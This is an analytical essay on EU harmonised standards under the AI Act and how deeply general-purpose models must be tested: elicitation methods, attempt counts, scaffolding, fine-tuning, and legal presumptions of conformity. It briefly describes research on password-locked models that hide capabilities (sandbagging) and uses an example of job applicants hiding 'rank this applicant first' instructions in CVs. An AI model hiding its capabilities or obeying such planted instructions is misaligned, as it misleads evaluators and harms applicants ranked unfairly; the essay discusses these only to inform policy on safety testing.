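# Harmonised standards, presumption of conformity and how deeply AI models must be tested

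## What harmonised standards are, and what it means to test an AI model deeply

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that a recognised standards body writes, at the European Commission's request, to support an EU law. Companies do not have to follow it, but those that do can benefit from a presumption of conformity. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that these companies meet the legal requirements it covers, until someone shows otherwise. The EU has long regulated toys, machinery and pressure equipment this way, and its AI Act, in force since August 2024, extends the method to artificial intelligence.

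Testing depth is how hard testers try to bring out what an AI model can do before they report a result. The same model can fail at a task in one test and succeed in the next because the tester words the request better or allows more tries. A legal duty to test a model therefore means little until someone decides how much effort the test must involve. No harmonised standard does this. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission has cited one standard under the Act, on quality management. It had not yet requested any for general-purpose models, which include the large language models behind chatbots.

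### The EU method since 1985

European lawmakers used to write technical specifications for each product into the law, and then had to amend the law as technology changed. *The 'New Approach'*, a guide from CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, describes this "Old Approach" and notes that it survives for cars, food and cosmetics. In May 1985 national ministers agreed that the law should state only "essential requirements" and that standards organisations should work out the technical detail (Council of the EU, *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach*, 1985). The standards are still voluntary, but a producer who departs from them has to prove that the product meets the law.

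According to CEN, an essential requirement defines a result to achieve or a risk to address and leaves the technical solution open. For example, EU toy law requires that small children cannot swallow or inhale the parts of their toys. The matching standard describes a small cylinder, and a part that fits inside it fails. The law can stay unchanged for decades while engineers revise the test.

The ministers attached two conditions. Standards had to guarantee quality with regard to the essential requirements, and public authorities had to keep their responsibility for safety. The resolution therefore included a safeguard clause, which lets a member state pull a dangerous product from the market even when its papers are in order. The state must then give its reasons. One reason the Council of the EU foresaw was a shortcoming in the standard itself, since a product can meet a standard that demands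 too little and still be dangerous.

Later reforms kept this design. The current version is the New Legislative Framework of 2008, and *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) places the AI Act within it. The Act requires accuracy, for instance, but leaves it mostly to standards to define what that involves. Regulation 1025/2012 governs how the Commission and the standards bodies deal with each other. The Commission has proposed a regulation to replace it, as Adach reported in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026).

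### Who writes the standards, and how they gain legal effect

Three organisations can write harmonised standards: CEN, its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, and the telecommunications body ETSI. According to CEN-CENELEC, CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, and the Danish standards body runs its secretariat. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that over 1,000 experts contribute across five working groups and the national standards bodies, and that experts apply to join through the national bodies. JTC 21 adopts international standards where they suit EU law and otherwise writes its own. European Commission officials attend its meetings but cannot vote. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials were registered as observers and that it has no power to interfere with a standard's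 technical content, provided that the content fits the law.

A harmonised standard starts with a standardisation request, a formal decision in which the Commission asks the standards bodies to support a particular law. According to *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026), the request identifies the legal provisions that need standards, sets target dates and indicates the type of document expected. The Commission issued its first AI request in 2023, before the Act was final, and an amended one in 2025. The request covers ten areas, including risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, all for "high-risk" systems such as those that employers use in hiring. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, points out that the request leaves out the Act's obligations for general-purpose models. JTC 21 could still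 write a standard on testing such models, but it could not become a harmonised standard unless a request covered it.

A finished standard gains legal effect when it is cited in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette of laws. The Commission first checks the text against the law. If satisfied, it adopts a decision that publishes the standard's reference, and an annex maps the legal requirements to the standard's clauses. The European Parliament or a member state can object afterwards, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. One AI standard, EN 18286, has completed this process. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's decision gave it legal effect on 14 October, according to the regulatory database Digital Policy Alert. It covers how a provider of high-risk systems organises its own work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*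 (2026) lists governance, life cycle control and documentation.

A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a member state has approved to check products against the law and has notified to the Commission. Not every product needs one. The 1985 resolution accepted a third party's certificate or test results, or the manufacturer's own declaration, and let each law narrow the choice. It called for an independent body's attestation when a manufacturer followed no standard, which gave manufacturers a practical reason to follow standards. The AI Act provides for notified bodies in its chapter on high-risk systems. Its chapter on general-purpose models has no equivalent, and a company can release such a model without an outside certificate.

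### How testers bring out what a model can do

Elicitation means bringing out a model's full capability during a test. The techniques differ in cost and in the access they require.

Prompting takes the fewest resources. The tester rewords the request, adds worked examples or tells the model to reason step by step. The form of a question can also matter. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) warns that multiple-choice tests may misjudge what models know about chemical or biological weapons. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* starts by noting that simple prompting often fails to show everything a model can do.

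A tester can also repeat the same request. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a request that fails nine times may succeed on the tenth. An attacker needs only one success if they can recognise a working answer.

Computing at run time is the processing a model uses while it works on a problem, rather than during training. Testers limit it with a budget of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. With a larger budget, the model can reason for longer, check its work and start over. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), researchers gave models larger token budgets, condensed the earlier part of long sessions so that the models could carry on, and let them submit answers repeatedly.

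Scaffolding is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A model asked to break into a test computer can only describe an attack without a scaffold, but with one it can run a command, read the error message and try another. The inference-compute researchers used one simple scaffold throughout, and they caution that a custom-built one can substantially change a model's score on the same test. A badly chosen scaffold can also distort the result by losing information before it reaches the model.

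Fine-tuning goes further, because it changes the model itself through additional training on chosen data. Researchers have tested it on password-locked models, which they trained to show certain skills only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They could then see whether fine-tuning brought the skills back without the password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes fine-tuning as the most widely adopted way to recover hidden capability, needing only a small number of correct demonstrations. An outsider can fine-tune any model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces. If the developer keeps the weights private and sells no fine-tuning service, an outsider would have to steal them first. Whether a test should include fine-tuning therefore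 depends partly on how the developer releases the model.

Testers who act as attackers work within an attack budget, meaning the time, money, skill, attempts and computing they are given. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety framework, which ties this effort to the resources of the people who might misuse the model. The assessors gave the developer 75% on this point. They wanted to know what resources it assumed those people had and how much computing it spent on fine-tuning. The principle is sensible, but an outsider cannot tell whether a test followed it without such figures.

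### Why a low score is hard to read

If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in testing, it can do that task. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the tester may not have tried hard enough. The second case is called under-elicitation, and it means the test result is lower than what a determined user could get from the same model.

Regulators and safety teams want tests to give an upper bound on what a model can do. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as producing a number that the model's later scores will not exceed. Tests more naturally yield a lower bound. The inference-compute study presents its own results as a "conservative lower bound", because more elaborate methods might have got more out of the same models. A test result can serve as an upper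 bound only if the testers tried at least as hard as any later user will, and Redwood Research calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question". The bound can also stop holding after the test is over. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have repeatedly drawn new capabilities out of existing models, sometimes long after release.

The number of attempts alone can make a large difference to a test's result. Suppose that a model succeeds at a harmful task in 2% of attempts, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 18% for ten attempts and 87% for a hundred.

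If a model has a 2% chance of completing a task on each attempt, a tester who stops after ten attempts will see only failures about 82% of the time, and may report in good faith that the model could not do the task. At 95% confidence, ten straight failures rule out only success rates above about 26%. A hundred straight failures lower that limit to about 3%, but at that rate an attacker who keeps trying would still have good odds of success.

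Real attempts are not fully independent. Suppose the tester has ten wordings of the request. One works 20% of the time and the other nine never work, so the average success rate is still 2%. The result of a hundred attempts now depends on how the tester divides them among the wordings.

| How the tester spends the attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 100 independent attempts at 2% each | 87% |
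| One wording, picked at random and repeated 100 times | 10% |
| All ten wordings, ten attempts each | 89% |

An attacker who learns from each failure could do better than any row of the table shows. A rule that required only "one hundred attempts" would therefore leave the depth of testing mostly undefined, because a provider could comply by submitting the same weak prompt a hundred times.

### Who decides how much is enough

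The developer of a general-purpose model now largely decides how much testing to do. The Commission points developers to a voluntary Code of Practice, which carries no presumption of conformity. A harmonised standard would give much of that decision to a committee such as JTC 21.

A standards committee might not be willing to set the number of attempts a test must make. The Joint Research Centre wants AI standards to be precise enough for others to verify compliance, and it notes that documents containing only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity. But it doubts that standards for accuracy, one of the ten areas in the existing request, can set metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system or fully specify how to measure them. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* adds that European standards-writers typically avoid hard normative questions. The number of attempts raises such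 a question, because it depends on how large a chance of missing a dangerous capability society will accept.

People outside the committee also have trouble seeing who would make that choice. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. It had asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, and officials replied that they held no documents showing them. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman called on the Commission to make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

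If nobody sets the required testing effort in advance, people will argue about it after something goes wrong. Under the 1985 resolution, a product had to be safe when people used it for its intended purpose, and lawmakers could add foreseeable use in certain cases. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so after a serious misuse, lawyers would dispute whether the developer should have foreseen it and whether it was reasonable to stop testing after ten failed attempts. Could a standard settle in advance how many attempts are enough, and with what tools and computing power?

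## What the AI Act and the courts say a presumption of conformity does

The AI Act allows for a harmonised standard on how deeply developers must test their models. The current text of Article 40(1), in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, applies the presumption of conformity to general-purpose AI models as well as high-risk systems. For models, the presumption covers the duties in Sections 2 and 3 of Chapter V. Section 2 applies to all general-purpose models and includes duties such as technical documentation. Section 3, which consists of Article 55, adds model evaluation and other duties for models with systemic risk, the Act's class for the most capable models. A standard on testing depth would support Article 55.

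### From request to presumption

The Commission has considerable control over the first step, the standardisation request. Under the chapter of Regulation 1025/2012 on *European standards and European standardisation deliverables*, it sets the deadline and the requirements for the requested document's content. It could therefore ask for a standard that specifies a minimum number of attempts, an amount of computing or a rule on fine-tuning. A committee of member-state representatives votes on the request, and the standards bodies then have one month to say whether they accept it.

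Article 40(2) obliges the Commission to issue requests for standards "without undue delay". This duty is unqualified for high-risk systems but covers general-purpose models only "as applicable". In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the Act, added to the article a duty to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and older product laws together. The addition concerns high-risk systems and does not address model testing.

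The standards bodies draft the standard, and Regulation 1025/2012 requires them to work by consensus. The Commission can request a minimum number of test attempts, but the experts still have to agree on one. The Commission and the standards bodies then check the finished text against the request, and the Commission must also be satisfied that it meets the legal requirement it aims to cover. A text could pass one check and fail the other. For example, if the Commission requested at least fifty attempts, a standard that required fifty would comply with the request, but fifty might be too few to satisfy the law. Once the standard satisfies the law, the Commission has to cite it "without delay", and the presumption of conformity starts with that citation.

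### How far the presumption reaches

A provider benefits from the presumption only "to the extent that those standards cover" the duty in question. Suppose a standard required a hundred attempts at each dangerous task, spread over ten wordings, with a scaffold that lets the model run commands, but did not mention fine-tuning. A developer that followed it could rely on the presumption for the attempts, wording and tools. If the developer also published the model's weights, so that anyone could fine-tune it, the Commission could argue that the standard did not cover this part of the evaluation and that the developer still had to show it had done enough.

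The developer would probably reply that the committee had thought about fine-tuning and decided against it. Much would then depend on whether the annex that maps the standard's clauses to the law matched the standard to the whole evaluation duty, which would favour the developer, or only to tests of the unmodified model, which would favour the Commission. To prevent this dispute, a committee would have to list what its standard leaves out.

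A vague clause, such as one requiring "sufficient" elicitation, would formally cover the duty, but the developer would still have to prove that its effort was sufficient, just as it would without a standard.

### What it takes to rebut the presumption

The Act sets no separate procedure or standard of proof for rebutting the presumption. For high-risk systems, the relevant provision is Article 79, which requires a national market surveillance authority to evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk. If the system breaks the rules, the authority orders the provider to correct or withdraw it. If the provider fails to act, the authority can restrict the system and must then give the Commission and the other member states its reasons.

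The authority might show that the provider did not follow the standard. It can also accept that the provider followed it but argue that the standard falls short of the law, since Article 79 lists shortcomings in harmonised standards among the possible reasons for non-compliance. If the Commission agrees, Article 81 requires it to start the formal objection procedure. Article 82 also lets an authority act against a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous, and the authority then has no presumption to rebut.

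The Commission alone is competent to supervise general-purpose models, as the European Parliament and Council restated in 2026, and it does so through its AI Office. It would therefore have to rebut a presumption that it had itself created by citing a standard.

Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model itself, either because the provider's documents are insufficient or because it is investigating systemic risk. If its testers used ten times the computing power that a standard requires and got the model to do something the provider's test missed, that result would not be enough to rebut the presumption. Article 55 obliges the provider to evaluate the model in a certain way, and the provider did so. The Commission would have to show that the standard's protocol did not reflect the state of the art, and so admit that its citation of the standard was wrong or out of date.

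The Commission might not need to go that far. If its evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, Article 93 lets it request measures to reduce the risk, even from a developer that tested exactly as the standard required. The presumption would mainly help the developer avoid a fine for testing too little. Such fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To impose one, the Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

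### Formal objections

A member state or the European Parliament can object to a standard before or after citation. Under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012, the objector must explain in detail why the standard "does not entirely satisfy" the law, and the Commission consults experts before it decides. If the objection was that a testing standard's clause on the number of attempts had become too weak, the Commission could exclude that clause from the citation and leave the rest in force.

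The committee of member states only advises the Commission on an objection made before a standard is cited, but after citation it votes under a stricter procedure and can block the Commission's decision. Removing a weak testing clause would therefore take more political agreement than keeping it out. A safety researcher who finds that the required testing effort is too low cannot file an objection, and would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to file one.

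### Standards and notified bodies

Following harmonised standards also lets some providers of high-risk systems avoid a notified body. The European Commission's *Article 43* allows a provider of biometric systems, such as face recognition, to choose between checking its own system and going to a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards. The provider must use a notified body if no standard exists or if it applied only part of one. If the Commission cited the standard with a restriction, the provider must use a notified body for the restricted part. For the Act's other listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, providers check their own systems whether or not they follow a standard.

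A different rule applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety law. If that law lets manufacturers skip outside assessment by following standards, they may do so only if they also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The 2026 amendments kept this condition and clarified that adding a high-risk AI component does not by itself require a manufacturer to use a notified body.

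A provider that avoids a notified body also avoids an outside assessor that might test its system more thoroughly. Under Annex VII of the AI Act, the notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the notified body, the body must carry out adequate tests itself. For biometric systems, a standard with a shallow testing clause would therefore do harm in two ways, by requiring too little testing and by removing the outside assessor that could have required more.

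General-purpose models have no such outsider, so their developers would follow a testing standard for a different reason, set out in Article 55.

### What Article 55 requires, and how a developer can prove it

Article 55 of the AI Act, as reproduced in the non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing, in which testers act as attackers. The article does not specify a number of attempts, a computing budget or a rule on fine-tuning. The Act's recitals, which explain the articles, add little. Recital 114, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, calls for evaluation before a model first reaches the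 market and allows internal or independent external testers.

A standardised protocol can fall behind the state of the art in elicitation, because people agree on the protocol and stop changing it for a while as elicitation methods keep improving. A developer that follows a cited standard would keep its presumption of conformity until someone rebuts it or the Commission restricts or withdraws the citation. By then, the legal duty might require more than the standard does.

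Until a harmonised standard exists, developers can rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. The current Code has its own wording on elicitation. The Commission could formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU until 2026, when lawmakers removed that power, reasoning that codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate. Article 55 still refers to an "approved" code because lawmakers did not amend that sentence.

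Article 55 is also unclear about when developers can no longer rely on a code. They may use one "until a harmonised standard is published", but the article covers incident reporting and cybersecurity as well as evaluation. If the first standard covered only testing depth, it is unclear whether developers could still rely on the Code for cybersecurity. The sensible reading is that they could, because the standard's presumption applies only to the duties it covers. The Commission could settle this when it cites the standard.

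A developer that follows neither the Code nor a standard has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. For testing, it would have to justify its decisions about the number of attempts, the tools and the amount of computing, whereas one that followed the standard could cite the relevant clause.

### Common specifications as a fallback

The Commission can write technical rules itself, called common specifications, when the standards bodies do not produce a suitable standard. These specifications create the same presumption as a harmonised standard and have the same limit. Under the European Commission's *Article 41*, the Commission must first have requested a standard, and the standards bodies must have refused the request, missed the deadline, written a standard that does not comply with the request, or paid too little attention to fundamental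 rights. The Commission must also neither have cited a standard on the same duties in the Official Journal nor expect to cite one within a reasonable period.

These conditions rule out common specifications on model testing for now. The Commission has not requested a standard for Article 55, so nobody has refused a request or missed a deadline. To set testing effort itself, the Commission would first have to ask CEN, CENELEC or ETSI to write a standard on it.

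A developer could decline to follow common specifications, but it would have to justify its own solution as at least equivalent. The Commission's figures for testing effort would therefore become a benchmark even for developers that preferred another method. If the Commission later cited a standard on the same duties, it would have to repeal the overlapping specifications.

| Route for a developer under Article 55 | Available in December 2026? | Legal effect |
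|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Yes | Helps to demonstrate compliance, without a presumption |
| Harmonised standard | No, because the Commission has not requested one | Presumption for the duties it covers |
| Common specifications | No, because they require an earlier request | Presumption for the duties they cover, until a standard replaces them |
| The developer's own method | Yes | The developer must show the Commission that it is adequate |

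There is disagreement about how freely the Commission should use this power. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), recommends keeping it for "well-defined exceptional cases" and asks for better safeguards on transparency and participation. The Commission's October 2026 proposal to replace Regulation 1025/2012 would clarify when it can use common specifications. The proposal would also let companies use interim outputs of the standards process to support conformity, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). That could help with a subject like elicitation, where parts of a draft may be usable years before the whole text is ready.

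### Testing a model and classifying it

Article 40(1) does not mention Section 1 of Chapter V, where Articles 51 and 52 determine which models have systemic risk. Only those models are subject to Article 55. A standard could therefore govern how a developer tests a model with systemic risk without governing which models are classified that way.

Under Article 51, a model belongs to the class if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can also designate a model that has equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the model's size, training data, number of users and results in benchmarks and evaluations.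 The Commission can change the threshold and the criteria through delegated acts, which the Parliament and the Council can block. Standards committees have no formal role in these decisions. The 2026 amendments did not change Articles 51 and 52.

Article 40(1) names neither the classification rules in Section 1 of Chapter V nor the quality management duty in Section 3 of Chapter III, yet the Commission has cited EN 18286, a quality management standard. The omission alone may therefore prove little. But a provider cannot conform to a classification as it can to a quality management standard, because classification is a judgement about the model. The one duty Section 1 imposes on providers is to notify the Commission within two weeks when a model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, and a presumption about testing effort would not change that duty.

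A standard could still influence classification by affecting how the Commission assesses a developer's evidence. A developer whose model exceeds the computing threshold may argue under Article 52 that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. If the developer submits low test scores, the Commission has to judge how much effort went into the testing, and a cited standard would be the obvious measure. The standard would not bind the Commission, but if it required only shallow testing, the Commission would find it harder to reject a compliant developer's evidence as too weak. A dangerous model might then no longer be classified as presenting systemic risk.

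Annex XIII raises the same issue for models below the threshold. Its criteria include a model's autonomy and the tools it can use, so a score from a test without scaffolding would be a poor basis for a decision on classification. But Article 55 does not require developers of unclassified models to test as deeply as the standard specifies. Unless the Commission ran its own tests, it might have only shallow results for the models it needs to decide about. The Commission could also adopt a standard's protocol as a benchmark in a delegated act. The protocol would then affect classification directly, without relying on Article 40.

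### James Elliott and the role of the courts

A dispute between James Elliott Construction and its supplier, Irish Asphalt, changed the legal status of harmonised standards. James Elliott had built a youth centre in Dublin on crushed rock from Irish Asphalt. The rock contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the building's floors and ceilings cracked. The contract required rock that complied with an Irish version of a harmonised standard. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU Court of Justice whether that court could interpret such a standard, and how far the standard bound an Irish court.

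In October 2016, the Court of Justice held in *James Elliott* (C-613/14) that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference, and that the Court could therefore interpret it. A private body writes the standard, but the Commission initiates and supervises the work, and publication gives the standard legal effects.

The Court also held that the Irish court did not have to use the standard's methods, or its timing, to establish whether the rock met the contract, and that the presumption that the rock was fit for use did not bind the Irish court when it applied ordinary Irish sales law. By the same reasoning, a company that buys access to an AI model and sues because the model is unsafe might be able to rely on tests that go deeper than the standard's, even if the developer had followed the standard fully. But the judgment concerned an older law on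 construction products, and the outcome in an AI case would depend on the contract and the national law.

The first consequence is that judges could decide what a clause on testing effort means. If a standard required "reasonable" elicitation, a national court could ask the Court of Justice whether ten attempts were reasonable. A clause that specified a number of attempts would leave less to interpret, although a court might still have to decide whether a hundred near-identical prompts count as a hundred attempts.

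*James Elliott* did not settle whether the Court could strike down a standard because it demands too little. A challenger could instead contest the Commission's decision to cite the standard, which is an act of an EU institution. Governments can do this directly within two months. Individuals and campaign groups face strict rules on standing and would often have to go through a national court. On compensation, *Legal Opinion on the European System of Harmonised Standards* (2024) rejects direct EU liability for the standards. Any liability would rest on the Commission's own conduct, including how it assesses a standard and decides on formal objections.

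The judgment also made the Commission more careful by some accounts and slower by others. DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's trade association, blames procedures introduced after the case for "significant delays and obstacles" in citation in *Assessing merits and bottlenecks in Europe's standardisation system* (2024). BusinessEurope (2026), an employers' federation, complains of the "judicialisation" of standards and argues that it has made companies less willing to take part. Both groups represent companies that would benefit from easier citation, but delay is a real problem for a testing standard, which would lose value with every month it waited.

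### Public.Resource.Org and public access

Standards bodies fund part of their work by selling copies of standards, so a company or citizen may have to pay to read a text with legal effects. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that publishes legal documents, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for free access to four harmonised standards. Three concerned toys, and the fourth described how to simulate wear on coated items before measuring how much nickel they release. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, including their copyright.

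In March 2024 the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's refusal to disclose harmonised standards (C-588/21 P). It reasoned that these standards form part of EU law and that people must be able to find out what the law requires of them or of the products they use, so there was an overriding public interest in disclosure. The ruling concerned access to documents that the Commission holds, and the Court did not decide that the standards had no copyright.

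Outsiders could therefore read a clause on testing effort, and researchers could check whether a hundred attempts with a given scaffold were enough. Attackers could also learn from it what a compliant developer might not have tried. That risk seems acceptable for general rules on attempts, tools and computing, but harder to accept for test questions about, say, making a pathogen more dangerous. EU access law has a separate exception for public security that applies even when there is an overriding public interest in disclosure, but a secret annex would fit badly with the Court's reasoning that people must be able to know the law. Drafters could avoid the conflict by putting the required effort in the standard and keeping dangerous test material out of it.

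The case has also strained relations with the international standards bodies, whose texts CEN and CENELEC often adopt. BusinessEurope attributes the strain mainly to copyright concerns and wants the revised regulation to provide compensation. Adach lists access to standards and uncertainty about their legal status among the problems behind the October 2026 proposal. The dispute with the international bodies could affect a testing standard based on one of their texts.

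### What the presumption does not do in a liability case

The presumption concerns compliance with the AI Act and does not protect a developer from paying damages. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. People who suffer injury or certain other harm because of a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was at fault.

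Under the directive, a court takes safety requirements into account when it decides whether a product was defective. If the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm, the court presumes a defect. The directive contains no matching presumption for a manufacturer that followed a harmonised standard. A manufacturer can escape liability if the defect resulted from compliance with legal requirements, but a developer would struggle to use this defence for a voluntary standard. Another defence, which member states may exclude in some cases, applies when no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. If published elicitation methods would have exposed the defect, a developer could not rely on that defence merely because the standard had not required them.

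## What the European AI standards written so far say about testing

The European AI standards and drafts whose text is public require providers to plan tests, decide what counts as a pass and keep records, but let them choose how much testing to do. None sets a number of attempts, a computing budget or a rule on fine-tuning. They are written for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants.

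### What the Commission asked for

The standards bodies call the European Commission's 2023 and 2025 requests M/593 and M/613. The second, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), aligned the text with the final AI Act and set new deadlines, but kept the same ten areas and scope.

Under the Commission's request, standards must include, where applicable, "methods for verification, validation and testing procedures" and "objectively verifiable criteria". A minimum number of attempts would fit this wording well, because an inspector can easily check it. But the Commission also accepts "process-based" specifications, so a standard that only requires the provider to write and follow a test plan could satisfy the request.

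The Commission goes into most detail on accuracy. Standards must require providers to choose accuracy metrics, declare them and measure them reliably. The Commission defines accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task its makers designed it for. Testers who use elicitation often look for capabilities that nobody designed, such as a chatbot's ability to help plan a cyberattack, so even a demanding accuracy standard could leave these untested.

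On robustness and cybersecurity, the request mostly refers back to Article 15 of the Act. Robustness there means coping with errors and faults, and cybersecurity means resisting outsiders who try to change how a system behaves. The Commission wants risk management to be a continuous process throughout the system's life. The request gives no figures for testing effort in any of these areas.

Standards must also take account of the "generally acknowledged" state of the art, which the Commission equates with accepted good practice. This does not necessarily include "the latest scientific research still in an experimental stage", and new elicitation techniques usually begin as such research. If the Commission reused this definition in a request on general-purpose models, a committee could leave out a technique published a few months earlier that attackers could already use. The Code of Practice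 defines "state of the art" more strictly.

Under the request's drafting rules, if a standard covers a legal requirement only in part, its annex must list what is missing. A similar rule would help with a testing standard for general-purpose models, because a committee that left fine-tuning out of its test protocol would have to say so.

### Why the Joint Research Centre expects few fixed numbers

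In its 2024 brief, the Joint Research Centre says standards may be unable to prescribe how to measure robustness for every system, and it has a similar doubt about accuracy thresholds. It thinks standards should instead help providers define their own metrics and test protocols, "explicitly defining the conditions under which robustness assessment has to be carried out". Because new cybersecurity threats keep emerging, it suggests that standards set security objectives and specify how tests should verify them. It also expects providers to test whether their risk management measures work, using suitable metrics and thresholds.

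The Centre's main reason is that high-risk systems differ so much. Few tests suit both a system that ranks job applicants and one that controls part of a power grid. This reason is weaker for the most capable general-purpose models, because only a few companies develop them, they work in similar ways, and regulators worry about much the same dangerous tasks in each. A committee could more easily agree on a minimum number of attempts for these models than for all high-risk systems together.

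Test conditions could also include a minimum amount of testing. For example, a standard could let the provider choose the robustness metric but require tests on at least a thousand manipulated inputs. The Centre does not propose such a minimum, but nothing in its brief rules it out.

### What EN 18286 requires on testing

The Commission cited EN 18286, the quality management standard, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC circulated the draft, *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), for comment in October 2025. JTC 21 could have changed the wording before it finished the standard in July 2026, so the draft is good evidence of the committee's approach but cannot prove what the final clauses require.

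Clause 8.4 of the draft requires the provider to write test plans and procedures that suit the system's intended purpose and the foreseeable misuse the provider has identified. The plans must include methods and "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results. They must also follow best practice and be reproducible, in particular by setting out the conditions for testing. Before the system goes on the market, the provider must validate it, which means checking that it can meet the requirements of its intended purpose. The provider decides how often to repeat the validation.

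The numerical limits set the pass mark, but not how hard the provider has to look for failures. Suppose a company sells a system that ranks job applicants, and some applicants may hide instructions in their CVs, such as "rank this applicant first" in white text. The company could set a limit of zero successful manipulations, test ten doctored CVs and record a pass. A competitor could test ten thousand against the same limit. Both would have a plan, a pass mark and a result on file, but the competitor's result would be much stronger evidence.

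An authority could object that testing ten doctored CVs falls short of best practice, but the draft does not define best practice, so the authority would first have to establish what it is. The reproducibility requirement is more useful, because the company would have to record how many CVs it tried and how it doctored them, and an inspector could then see how shallow the test was.

The draft also requires the provider to supply the resources its quality management system needs, including staff, testing infrastructure and time. An attack budget consists mainly of these resources, but the provider decides how much of each is necessary.

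### What its annex covers

Annex ZA of the draft matches its clauses to the articles of the AI Act. These entries matter most for testing:

| Duty in the AI Act | Clause in the draft | Coverage in Annex ZA |
|---|---|---|
| Article 17(1)(d): procedures for examination, testing and validation, and their frequency | 8.4 | Covered |
| Article 17(1)(g): the risk management system | 8.1 | Covered if the provider's risk management system complies with Article 9 |
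| Article 17(2): proportionality and the required degree of rigour | None | Not covered |
| Article 11(1), first sentence: technical documentation | 8.7.1 | Covered |
| Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | None | Not listed |

Article 17(2) lets providers adapt their quality management to their size, as long as they keep the rigour needed to comply with the Act. This provision is the closest Article 17 comes to a rule on how thorough testing must be, and the draft leaves it out. A provider that followed the draft's clause on testing could therefore claim that it had the right procedures, but would still have to show that they were rigorous enough. The draft also leaves out Article 15, so the provider would get no presumption that its system was accurate, robust or secure.

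There is also some doubt about whether EN 18286 can create a presumption of conformity with Article 17. For high-risk systems, Article 40(1) names only Section 2 of Chapter III, which contains Articles 8 to 15. In its 2025 request, the European Commission described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15 but also asked for a standard on Article 17.

Annex ZA of the draft offers a presumption of conformity with "essential requirements", which the draft defines elsewhere as the requirements in Section 2. On a strict reading, the presumption would cover only the sentence on technical documentation in Article 11(1), because every other duty that the annex marks as covered is outside Section 2.

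In practice, authorities will probably accept EN 18286 as evidence of compliance with Article 17, because the Commission requested and cited the standard, and CEN-CENELEC presents it as a clearer route to conformity with that article in particular. Only the EU Court of Justice could definitively settle whether the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17. The answer matters little for testing depth, because even a full presumption for Article 17(1)(d) would protect the provider's choice to have test procedures without establishing that testing with ten doctored CVs was enough.

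### The risk management draft

JTC 21's draft standard on risk management, EN 18228, lets providers decide how much risk is acceptable. It requires them to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to the scope of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

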